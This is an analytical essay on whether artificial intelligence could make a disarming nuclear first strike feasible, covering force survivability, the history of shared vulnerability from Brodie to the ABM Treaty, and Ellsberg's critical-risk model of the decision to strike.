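# AI, the Disarming Nuclear Strike and the Future of Shared Vulnerability

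## What a disarming strike is and what retaliation depends on

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Between great powers, it rests on the expectation that whoever strikes first will suffer devastation in return. A disarming strike, which strategists also call a splendid first strike, is an attempt to destroy a rival's nuclear forces so completely that the rival cannot retaliate to serious effect. No state has ever launched one against a nuclear-armed rival, and for most of the nuclear age the great powers have spent heavily to make sure that none could succeed. The question now is whether artificial intelligence could make such a strike feasible.

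### First strikes, second strikes and surprise

A first strike is the opening nuclear attack of a war, and a second strike is retaliation by the side that was attacked. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. The size of an arsenal in peacetime is therefore a poor guide to its deterrent value, as the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued in the 1950s. A thousand warheads at two known airfields may deter less than forty on a submarine that nobody can find. When two rivals each have a second-strike capability against the other, they are in a state of shared vulnerability, better known as mutual assured destruction.

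Counterforce means targeting an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Every disarming strike is a counterforce attack, but a state may also plan counterforce attacks for damage limitation, which means reducing the harm enemy weapons could do without hoping to eliminate it.

Timing also affects how many weapons a disarming strike can catch. A bolt from the blue is a disarming strike launched in peacetime, without a preceding crisis, when many mobile launchers are in their garrisons, many submarines are in port and bombers are parked at their bases. Pre-emption is striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. Commanders disperse their weapons in a crisis, so a pre-emptive attacker would find fewer of them in known places and face a harder task, under the pressure of believing that waiting is worse.

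Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, draw a similar distinction in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). They define first-strike stability as the condition in which no state can launch a surprise attack without significant fear of a devastating reply. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure on either side to strike first during a confrontation. Strengthening one can weaken the other. Large automatic retaliation is an excellent deterrent to a surprise attack but, as Geist and Lohn point out, is likely to cause disaster in a crisis, when forces are moving and signals are ambiguous.

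### How nuclear forces survive an attack

The political scientist Daryl Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), gives physical reasons why disarming a nuclear rival is hard. Nuclear weapons are small, so a defender can hide them. Each is so destructive that an attacker who misses even a few may face catastrophe. Missile defences are imperfect, so any weapons that survive will probably get through. Experts disagree about how likely and how large retaliation must be to deter an attack. Optimists, on Press's account, think a small chance of losing a couple of cities will stop almost any leader. Pessimists think retaliation must be assured and far larger, because deterrence has to hold even against a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Nearly all nuclear-armed governments have built their forces to meet the pessimists' standard, though China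 was for years the exception.

The oldest protection for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) is hardening, which means placing them in silos, reinforced underground shafts that only a close hit will destroy. Satellites can detect silos, so the missiles' safety also depends on how many there are. The United States has 400 such missiles with one warhead on each. An attacker who assigned two warheads to every silo, to allow for misses and failures, would use 800 warheads to destroy 400. The exchange favours the attacker when each missile carries several warheads that can fly to separate targets. Russia's heaviest silo-based missiles can carry ten, so two attacking warheads might destroy ten, which makes these missiles tempting targets as well as valuable weapons.

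Mobile launchers, large vehicles that carry missiles by road or rail, depend on concealment instead. Geist and Lohn explain that an attacker who can't follow a launcher continuously can threaten it in the field only by bombarding its whole patrol area, which is practical only if other intelligence narrows the area down.

Submarines are the best-hidden nuclear forces. They can stay submerged for months in water that is almost opaque to radar. An American missile submarine carries 20 missiles, each loaded with four or five warheads on average, so a single boat that escaped a disarming strike could deliver 80 to 100 warheads.

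Bombers are the most exposed of the three while on the ground, and survive by dispersing or taking off in time. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen et al., 2026) estimates that Ukrainian drones destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95 bombers in June 2025. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was not attempting a disarming strike, but the raid showed how vulnerable parked aircraft are even to cheap conventional weapons.

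A state that doubts all these protections can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Launch on warning leaves leaders only minutes to judge whether the warning is real.

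Press argues that better accuracy has made hardening less effective, and that better sensors and data processing are weakening concealment. AI mainly affects concealment, so the mix of silos, launchers and submarines matters a great deal to the argument.

### Who relies on what

The following figures are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* gives the split between Russia's silos and mobile launchers. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The aircraft column leaves out the shorter-range American and Russian aircraft that can also carry nuclear weapons.

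| State | Usable warheads | Deployed | Land-based ICBM launchers | Missile submarines | Main nuclear aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 126 silos, 198 mobile | 13 | 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 silos | 14 | 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | about 34 | about 340 silos, 132 mobile | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | none | 4 | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | none | 4 | none |

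India has about 190 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60.

The United States relies most on its submarines, which carry more than half of its deployed warheads. It has no road-mobile launchers because the public would not accept them, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. Russia divides its forces more evenly between land and sea, and about three-fifths of its ICBM launchers are mobile.

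Britain relies on submarines alone, though it plans to buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs, with the mission to begin in the early 2030s. It keeps one submarine at sea at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard, and the rest of its force is in port, in maintenance or in storage. After a successful surprise attack on its bases, Britain's retaliation might depend on that one submarine. France keeps most of its warheads for its submarines, with a smaller number for fighter aircraft.

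China now has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nearly all of those warheads are stored apart from their launchers. This reduces the risk of accident or unauthorised use, but it would leave China more exposed to an attack without warning than to one after weeks of tension, when crews would have had time to load and disperse the missiles. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, which hold about 320 silos. An attacker that could not tell the full silos from the empty ones would have to aim at them all.

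Warhead figures are more reliable for some countries than for others. The US estimate can be checked against an official count. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) gives the last one as 3,748 in September 2023, very close to the independent estimate. The Chinese figure is less certain. Kristensen and colleagues could not reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 from the forces they could observe unless they assigned up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, though SIPRI's estimates show a rise of only about 20 in 2025. Data on Russia will get worse because New START, the treaty that obliged Moscow and Washington to exchange figures on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026.

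### Three routes to disarming a rival

For retaliation to succeed, weapons must survive, someone must be able to order their use, and the weapons must reach their targets. An attacker can try to prevent any of these. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who wrote with Winter-Levy on AI and deterrence in *Foreign Affairs*, described these options in the 80,000 Hours interview.

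The most basic form of disarming strike destroys the weapons themselves. The attacker must locate submarines and mobile launchers as well as silos and air bases, and hit nearly all of them at almost the same moment.

Another way to prevent retaliation is to disable nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, people, procedures and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order nuclear use. The weapons may survive intact, but no valid order reaches them. The attacker has to keep the links broken, because the other side could still retaliate if they were restored.

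The last is to intercept what the rival launches. To stop a full Russian salvo, a missile defence would have to deal with hundreds of missiles, many carrying several warheads and perhaps decoys. After a disarming strike, it would face far fewer. Press argues that recent improvements in American radar will not create impenetrable defences, but they weaken the retaliation of a force that has already absorbed an attack.

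The routes therefore multiply one another. Suppose a state has *N* warheads, a share *s* survives the attack, a share *c* of the survivors receives an order to launch, and a share *p* of those gets past the defences. The expected number that arrive is

*N* × *s* × *c* × *p*.

If 5 per cent of a hypothetical arsenal of 300 warheads survives a first strike, 15 warheads remain. If half of those receive launch orders, and half of the ones launched get through defences, about four reach their targets. An attacker can therefore reduce retaliation sharply without being perfect at destroying warheads, blocking orders or intercepting what is launched. But four warheads could still destroy four cities, and four is only an average. Warheads on the same submarine survive or are lost together, so the attacker might face none or dozens.

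### How AI entered the argument

Geist and Lohn describe an early attempt to use AI for counterforce. In the late 1980s, an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles. The technology was not good enough. By the 2010s, machine learning had made computers much better at recognising objects in images, and the goal looked more achievable.

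RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017, with about 50 participants in total, on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. At the second, in San Francisco, the organisers asked whether AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear-security specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed, arguing that most machine-learning systems are inherently open to deception and that a defender could therefore learn to fool the trackers.

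Geist and Lohn's report on the workshops sorted the experts into camps. "Complacents" thought there was too little data and the problem was too hard for AI to matter much. "Alarmists" expected AI to expose existing forces, or at least to frighten the states that own them. "Subversionists" focused on an adversary's ability to trick the AI. That ability might restore a defender's confidence or, if the AI was part of a warning system, encourage an attacker.

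Geist and Lohn's most influential claim in the report was that a tracking system need only seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does. A state cannot inspect its rival's secret programmes or be sure that the rival will never use what it has. If it fears for its retaliatory force, it may build more weapons or prepare to fire them sooner. Destroying mobile launchers remained technically difficult. Even if the attacker knew a launcher's exact position, the launcher could move while the weapon was in flight, so the attacker would need either several nuclear warheads for each launcher or weapons based very close by.

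Geist and Lohn supported these claims with expert judgement and historical examples. They pointed to Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia revealed in 2015, as a sign of how a state worried about American counterforce and missile defence might respond. They also conceded that their participants from the AI field were probably more concerned with safety than most people in it, so the complacent view may have been underrepresented.

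Geist and Lohn had excluded superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because they reasoned that it would either save humanity or destroy it, making nuclear strategy a side issue. In 2024, however, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that a decisive lead in AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. According to the summary of his claim in Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), superintelligent systems would find the enemy's weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. Goldstein and Salib were unsure about this, noting that nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple technology and that physics limits how far the sound of a submarine will carry in usable form. Much of the dispute since has been about speed and whether a threatened state would have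 time to respond.

By late 2026, a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies had found military researchers worried that American AI could help find and strike their country's missiles (Stanciuc, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, 2026). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the American nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). The review is evidence of what Chinese analysts fear, but it contains no official statement from Beijing and, as La Nouvelle Tribune observes, no demonstration that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, least of all mobile or hidden ones.

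Those who think AI could end a rival's deterrent expect a large enough lead to improve sensors, weapons, cyberattacks and defences together, faster than the weaker side can adapt. Sceptics such as Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that an attacker would have to find and stop almost all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once, while the opponent could hide, deceive and rebuild, and that no leader could be confident enough of the result to risk it. Geist and Lohn argue that the fear of being disarmed can lead to war whether or not the capability is real.

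## How shared vulnerability became the basis of nuclear deterrence

### Brodie and the American monopoly

The prevailing view in 1946 was that the atomic bomb favoured whoever struck first. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built it, called it a weapon of aggression, surprise and terror. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale University, replied in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that this was true only if the attacker had no retaliation to fear. He argued that no victory would be worth having if the victor lost its own cities hours or days after destroying its enemy's, because it would suffer far more than Germany had just suffered in defeat. Brodie thought the chief purpose of armed forces must therefore change from winning wars to averting them, and that the United States should begin by making sure it could retaliate after an attack.

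He thought a good chance of retaliation, or even just the belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack. He also thought it didn't matter much which side had more bombs. But he believed a state that could use the bomb without fear of substantial retaliation would be tempted to do so, and the most obvious example was a state with a monopoly on the bomb.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The idea of a preventive attack became widespread among American planners, according to the historian Gian Gentile, but striking first offended a powerful national ideal, and leaders who favoured it were often cryptic about it. A preventive attack also faced practical obstacles. The American stockpile held 9 warheads in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to the study *The Soviet Union versus the United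 States*. The air force had little experience of atomic operations, poor information about targets and no fighters to escort its bombers. The two sides' conventional forces were roughly even.

Even after the monopoly ended, American officials did not think atomic bombing would win a war quickly. In 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, listed war among four possible courses of action but recommended a military build-up instead. It concluded that an atomic blow would at best open the way to victory in a long war, with the Western armies fighting delaying actions while they mobilised. Geography also protected the United States from invasion, which reduced the pressure to act. *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, a chapter in Lawrence Freedman's history of nuclear strategy, describes a government that could put off hard choices.

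The restraint of Truman's advisers shows that a state with no nuclear retaliation to fear may still decline to attack. But they did not believe they could win quickly and easily, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a government would do if it did believe that.

### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

By 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead. That year, Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence "is not automatic". He wanted to refute the assumption, by then common in the West, that the two arsenals cancelled each other out.

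The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that the Russians had ten thousand warheads, each with its own missile, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He thought a Russian attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters that could be destroyed only if they fell within a bomb's crater, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack of that size.

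It followed that the Americans were measuring the wrong thing when, after Sputnik, they hurried to match Soviet rockets with rockets of their own. Wohlstetter listed what a retaliatory force must do:

1. Operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms.
2. Survive the enemy's attack.
3. Receive a decision to retaliate, though the attacker may have jammed the radios and destroyed the communication centres.
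4. Reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission.
5. Get past fighters and missile defences.
6. Destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

A weapon must clear all six hurdles, and one with an 80 per cent chance at each would clear them all only about one time in four. A feature that helps at one hurdle can also hurt at another. The Polaris submarine, then under development, would be hard to find but also hard to reach with an order. Its missiles were small, so they would carry fewer decoys and do less damage to a sheltered population. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000. If the inhabitants had strong blast shelters, the attacker would need about 60.

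A defender also could not rely on numbers alone. A squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, but a missile costing about $16 million could destroy it if it was unprotected. Wohlstetter thought the attacker had an advantage of about ten to one, even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed.

Some commentators took comfort from the uncertainty of it all. Wohlstetter thought they were confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. An attacker could study its opponent's weaknesses at every hurdle and choose the day. And what would deter it depended on what it stood to lose by waiting. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders faced a disastrous defeat elsewhere, revolt in Eastern Europe or an American attack, a surprise strike might seem the smaller risk. (The economist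 Thomas Schelling was working at about the same time on a model of how two sides' fear of attack could feed on itself.)

Wohlstetter was too pessimistic when he warned that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s. In his 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 25 to 50 operational intercontinental launchers. But McNamara's staff still used Wohlstetter's method to decide what to buy.

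### From damage limitation to assured destruction

McNamara did not at first believe in shared vulnerability. In the 1961 memorandum he asked for forces that could absorb an attack and then hit Soviet bomber bases and missile sites to limit further damage, while holding back enough weapons to destroy Soviet cities. He rejected a force that could only retaliate against cities, because deterrence might fail and such a force would do little to protect allies. In his 1962 "No Cities" speech he said publicly that the main targets in a nuclear war should be the enemy's forces, not its civilians.

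He also rejected a force able to disarm the Soviet Union. In a sudden attack, the United States had no prospect of destroying missile submarines at sea, or enough of a large force of missiles in scattered silos. Moscow could defeat the attempt at relatively low cost, and would probably find the threat intolerable and race to escape it.

Damage limitation has no obvious stopping point, however, because every new enemy missile is another target. The armed services proposed 2,300 silo-based Minuteman missiles by 1967, against McNamara's 900, and their plans as a whole would have cost nearly $10 billion more than his over five years. He thought the extra money would buy very little. By 1963 his department was justifying missile numbers by a new standard, "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a surprise attack.

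The new standard was partly a way to hold down budgets. In a memorandum to President Johnson that December, Kermit Gordon, the budget director, used the Pentagon's own analysis to question any Minuteman missiles beyond the 950 already approved. Another official doubted that the theory had produced the numbers. In a note sent with *Comment on DOD Memorandum*, a 1963 critique, the official predicted that Alain Enthoven, one of McNamara's chief analysts, would respond by changing the rationale for the figures but not the figures themselves.

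In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general in the Pentagon's research office, set out to find how many Americans each mix of defences could save, and at what cost. His study was meant to show how to limit damage well, but it did more than any other to discredit damage limitation. Kent describes the work in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008).

Kent's team compared fallout shelters, missile defences, bomber defences, submarine hunting and missile strikes on Soviet bases. A contractor used census data to draw circles around America's most populous places, each with a radius of about five miles, roughly the lethal reach of a one-megaton bomb. The team assumed that the Soviet Union would aim each missile where it would destroy the most, and would adjust its attack to whatever defences America built. It then divided the money so that an extra dollar would save the same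 number of people in every programme. With any other division, moving money from one programme to another would have saved more people.

The United States would have to spend about $28 billion, nearly half of it on missile defence, to keep 70 per cent of Americans alive against a Soviet force costing $37 billion. Some 60 million would still die. The cost-exchange ratio, meaning what one side must spend to cancel each unit of the other's spending, was 0.8, which made defence look affordable, though it rose to 1.7 for 90 per cent survival. But the team had converted Soviet costs at the official exchange rate. When it assumed that Soviet missiles cost about as much to build as American ones, the ratio rose to roughly 2 for 70 per cent survival and probably 6 for 90 per cent.

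McNamara concluded that America would probably lose this race and should avoid it. According to Kent, he instead proposed seeking a treaty with Moscow to restrict nationwide defences.

Kent wrote his account more than forty years later, after misplacing many of his graphs, but McNamara made the same argument at the time. In December 1964, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he wrote that Moscow could prevent the United States from assuring the survival of more than 80 per cent of its people, and at substantially less cost. Two years later, in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (1966), he estimated that a package built around a light missile defence of 25 cities would cost about $10 billion, and a heavier one covering 52 cities about $20 billion. This time he expected the Soviet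 Union to be able to restore its deterrent with new mobile missiles for roughly the same sums. The case against defences therefore held even without a large Soviet cost advantage, as long as Moscow was willing to pay.

### Why the ABM Treaty restricted defences

McNamara took this reasoning to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused by McNamara's explanation of why missile defences were destabilising. Kosygin's reaction fits what he had said in London in February 1967, that an anti-missile system was meant to save lives, not to take them.

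McNamara also faced opposition at home from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to deploy Nike-X, a defence against Soviet missiles. General John McConnell, the head of the Air Force, told a meeting in December 1966 that the Soviets were descendants of Genghis Khan who understood only force, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. In September 1967 McNamara gave way in part and announced a light system, aimed mainly at China's future missiles. In the same speech he warned that a heavy system would drive Moscow to expand its offensive forces until they cancelled it out, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967).

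The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. Each promised not to build a missile defence covering its whole territory. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one protecting its capital and the other a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to a single site. The treaty also banned missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space, and restricted large radars.

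A calculation Kent made in 1991 shows why missile defences worried people who feared a first strike, and why radars mattered as much as interceptors. In his example, 200 interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, would reduce the damage from 1,000 warheads aimed at 1,000 targets by 14 per cent. If radars could tell which warheads were heading for the most valuable targets, the reduction would be about 32 per cent. But if a first strike had already cut the retaliation from 1,000 warheads to 200, the same interceptors would stop 140 of them, unless decoys drew some interceptors away. The enemy therefore has reason to treat the defence as part of a plan to strike first.

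By limiting missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to leave their own people exposed so that the other would not fear for its deterrent. In 1967 Paul Doty, a Harvard scientist active in arms control, had called mutual deterrence an "unpleasant code by which to live", but said it had worked. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders accepted this philosophy or simply wanted to halt a race in which American technology was ahead. The treaty did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides went on to add thousands. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2001 and left the following year.

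### Jervis and the nuclear revolution

*The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), by the Columbia political scientist Robert Jervis, gives the fullest account of how shared vulnerability changes politics. Before nuclear weapons, a state protected its people by defeating the enemy's army. Once both sides have secure retaliatory forces, a state can win every battle and still lose its cities, so its safety depends on the enemy's restraint. Military superiority then brings little political advantage. A state with 10,000 warheads cannot impose its will on one with 2,000 if war would ruin both.

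Jervis drew several predictions from this. The great powers should not fight each other, and serious crises between them should be rare. When a crisis comes, the outcome should depend on which side cares more about what is at stake, which usually favours the state defending what it already has. Arms races should become pointless, because a state with a secure deterrent need not worry when its rival builds more weapons.

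Jervis knew that the superpowers had not behaved like this. They had built ever more accurate missiles and planned in detail to destroy each other's forces. He thought this was a mistake, and in 1984 had published *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*. The long peace between the superpowers fits his theory, but it also fits others, including the view that neither side wanted anything badly enough to fight for it.

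### Objections to living with vulnerability

Herman Kahn, a colleague of Wohlstetter's at RAND, attacked the idea early. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer that would destroy all human life if the enemy crossed a stated line. If deterrence were the only goal, such a machine would be close to ideal. Kahn expected readers to recoil from it, and he wanted them to see that what happens if deterrence fails also matters. A war that killed 20 million Americans would be a catastrophe, but the country might recover from it, whereas it could not recover from a war that killed 160 million. Kahn also doubted that the United States could credibly promise to fight for Europe if doing so meant losing its own cities.

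Colin Gray and Keith Payne developed this point about credibility in *Victory Is Possible* (1980). A president watching Soviet armies advance through West Germany would have to choose between giving way and starting a war that would destroy America, and Moscow might well expect him to give way. Gray and Payne wanted plans to destroy the Soviet leadership's means of control and attack Soviet forces, combined with American civil and missile defences. They thought this could hold American deaths to about 20 million. Kent's study suggests that this estimate was fragile, because the Soviet Union could have added missiles in response. On credibility, Jervis argued that deterrence requires leaders to believe only that a war might get out of control, not that the other side would coolly choose suicide.

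President Ronald Reagan objected to shared vulnerability on moral grounds. In March 1983 he asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them, and called for research into defences that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative alarmed Soviet leaders, who thought it might shield an attacker from retaliation already weakened by a first strike. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze proposed that any new defence must be able to survive attack and be cheaper to expand than the missiles needed to overwhelm it. The second condition was much like Kent's cost-exchange test, and the programme never produced a system that met it.

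More recent critics ask whether governments ever accepted vulnerability. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), an essay on American grand strategy, separates the rhetoric of nuclear policy from its operational history, and McNamara's papers show why the distinction is useful. By 1967 he was publicly calling assured destruction the essence of deterrence. But in his secret 1966 memorandum he observed that American forces put pressure on the Soviet Union to protect its ability to retaliate, and hoped that progress in anti-submarine warfare might discourage Moscow from relying on submarines. He also wrote that the United States could limit damage to itself while denying the Soviet Union any cheap way to secure its deterrent. Yet he was not planning to escape vulnerability, since his tables put American deaths at 28 per cent of the population in 1971 even if the United States struck first.

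In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Green argues that American officials in the 1970s did not trust the stalemate to last. They used arms control to steer competition away from numbers and towards quality, where the United States had strengths such as accurate missiles and the ability to track Soviet submarines. *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, goes further. It argues that states keep competing because a secure deterrent is hard to build and new technology can undo it, and because a state losing a conventional war may be desperate enough to use nuclear weapons.

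These critics better explain how governments behaved. Decades of counterforce spending count heavily against Jervis's theory if it describes what states do, but show only that states were slow to learn if it describes what they ought to do. McNamara's casualty figures still support Jervis on the narrower point that, even by the US government's own estimates, the competition had not freed the United States from the threat of ruin.

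### How certain retaliation must be

Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. McNamara, in his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, demanded the "certainty of suicide" for an attacker and insisted on planning for the worst plausible case. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, sided with Brodie in 1969. He wrote that political leaders would regard the loss of even one city to one hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder, whatever losses analysts thought acceptable. Press's optimists and pessimists still disagree about what deterrence requires.

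There is little evidence of how much destruction a country must threaten to deter a nuclear attack. In 1964 McNamara set the standard for assured destruction at a quarter of the Soviet population, about 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. He admitted that nobody could say precisely how much was needed and called the figures a reasonable assumption. Those who think a smaller threat is enough can point to China, which for decades kept a small force that a superpower might have hoped to destroy. In 1969 Soviet officials sounded out Washington about attacking Chinese nuclear sites, but Moscow did not attack. Fear of a few surviving bombs may have been one reason, though a war would have been daunting even if China had no bombs.

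The risk an attacker will accept depends on its situation. Bundy's judgement is persuasive for a leader in peacetime, who would be risking a tolerable situation for little gain. Wohlstetter was thinking of a leader who expects defeat, or an enemy strike within hours, and who might accept a risk of losing cities that would be absurd in peacetime.

The answer also determines how much AI would have to achieve to undermine deterrence. If a small chance of losing a few cities deters almost any leader, better tracking and defences change little until an attacker is nearly certain of complete success. If deterrence requires assured retaliation, it weakens much earlier, when a state's surviving weapons would probably still get through but a desperate rival might gamble that they would not.

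## How belief in a disarming strike changes the decision to attack

A leader who thinks a rival may be about to attack can wait or strike first. Waiting preserves the peace if the rival holds back, but if the rival attacks, the leader's country suffers the first blow. Striking first makes nuclear war certain, though perhaps less destructive than if the rival struck first. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, worked out how likely an attack must seem before striking first becomes the better choice.

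### Critical risk

Let *q* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will attack. Give each outcome a number for how good or bad the leader thinks it would be. Then

value of waiting = (1 − *q*) × peace + *q* × struck first.

Striking first has a value of its own. Setting the two equal and solving for *q* gives the threshold:

*q\** = (peace − strike first) / (peace − struck first).

Ellsberg called *q\** the critical risk. A leader prefers to strike if they think the probability of a rival attack is higher than *q\**, and to wait if they think it is lower. The numerator is what the leader gives up by starting a war that might never have happened, and the denominator is what the leader loses if the rival attacks first.

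An invented example shows how much the decision to attack depends on a leader's confidence in a disarming strike. Suppose the leader values peace at 0 and being struck first at −100. A successful first strike is worth −5, because of fallout, the reaction of other countries and the horror of having done it. A failed one is worth −95, because the rival retaliates in strength. If *p* is the probability the leader assigns to disarming the rival, the expected value of striking first is −5 − 90(1 − *p*).

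| Believed chance of disarming the rival | Value of striking first | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | −50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −14 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | −5.9 | about 0.06 |

A leader who sees no chance of disarming the rival will wait unless an attack looks almost certain, but one who is 90 per cent confident of disarming it will strike if the chance of being attacked seems higher than about one in seven. This threshold can fall without any change in either country's weapons, because *p* is only the leader's estimate of the chance that a strike would disarm the rival.

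Leaders with the same forces and intelligence may also arrive at different values of *p* because they disagree about what counts as success. Someone who shares McGeorge Bundy's view of losing even one city will count a strike as a failure if a single warhead gets through. The harm a leader expects from a successful strike matters as much as the last few points of confidence. If the leader put that harm at 20 instead of 5, the critical risk at 99 per cent confidence would be 0.21, higher than at 90 per cent confidence with the lower figure.

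A low critical risk is dangerous chiefly because warnings are unreliable. Suppose that in a tense week the leader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the rival is preparing to attack. The warning system detects 95 per cent of real preparations, but gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there are none. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is preparing to attack is about 16 per cent. A leader with a critical risk of 0.95 would wait for more information, but one with a critical risk of 0.14 would strike, even though about five in six such alarms are false. Ellsberg had this in mind when he wrote that if American forces were very vulnerable, a Soviet attack could be a rational response to ambiguous signs that any warning system occasionally produces.

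His remedy was to protect the retaliatory force, for example with submarines and mobile missiles, without making it much better at striking first. As the attacker's prospects worsen, striking first becomes almost as bad as being struck, and the critical risk approaches 1. At that point a leader would rather wait, even if certain that an attack was coming.

### Why a bolt from the blue needs more

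In a bolt from the blue, there is no crisis and the leader expects no attack, so *q* is 0. Waiting is then worth the same as peace, so a first strike makes sense only if it is better than peace. In the example it never is, because even a leader who is certain of success would get −5 by striking and 0 by waiting.

For such an attack to make sense, the leader must expect peace to turn out badly. Peace would have to be worth less than −5.9 if the leader is 99 per cent confident of success, less than −14 at 90 per cent and less than −50 at 50 per cent. Ellsberg listed several things that could lower the value of peace, including losses in a limited war, the defection of allies and uprisings at home. A worsening peace also makes a crisis more dangerous well before it justifies a surprise attack. If peace is worth −10 instead of 0, the critical risk for a leader who is 90 per cent confident of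 success falls from 0.14 to 0.04.

AI could make a strike look easier, and it could also make peace look worse. A government might think that a rival with much better AI would soon be able to dictate terms to it, and consider a preventive attack to stop the rival from growing stronger. But the government that is behind in AI, which has the most to fear from the future, is also the least likely to be able to disarm anyone. The government that is ahead has a better chance of success but less reason to want a war, unless it expects its lead to be brief.

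The economist David Tan makes a more pessimistic argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), which is about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all the cognitive work that people can), not nuclear war. In his model, the winner takes nearly everything, but whoever deploys first may cause a disaster that ruins both sides. Tan shows that because the disaster harms both sides whoever causes it, the harm cancels out when each side decides whether to move or wait, so it does not slow the race, however large it is. He presents this as a challenge to the intuition behind mutual assured destruction.

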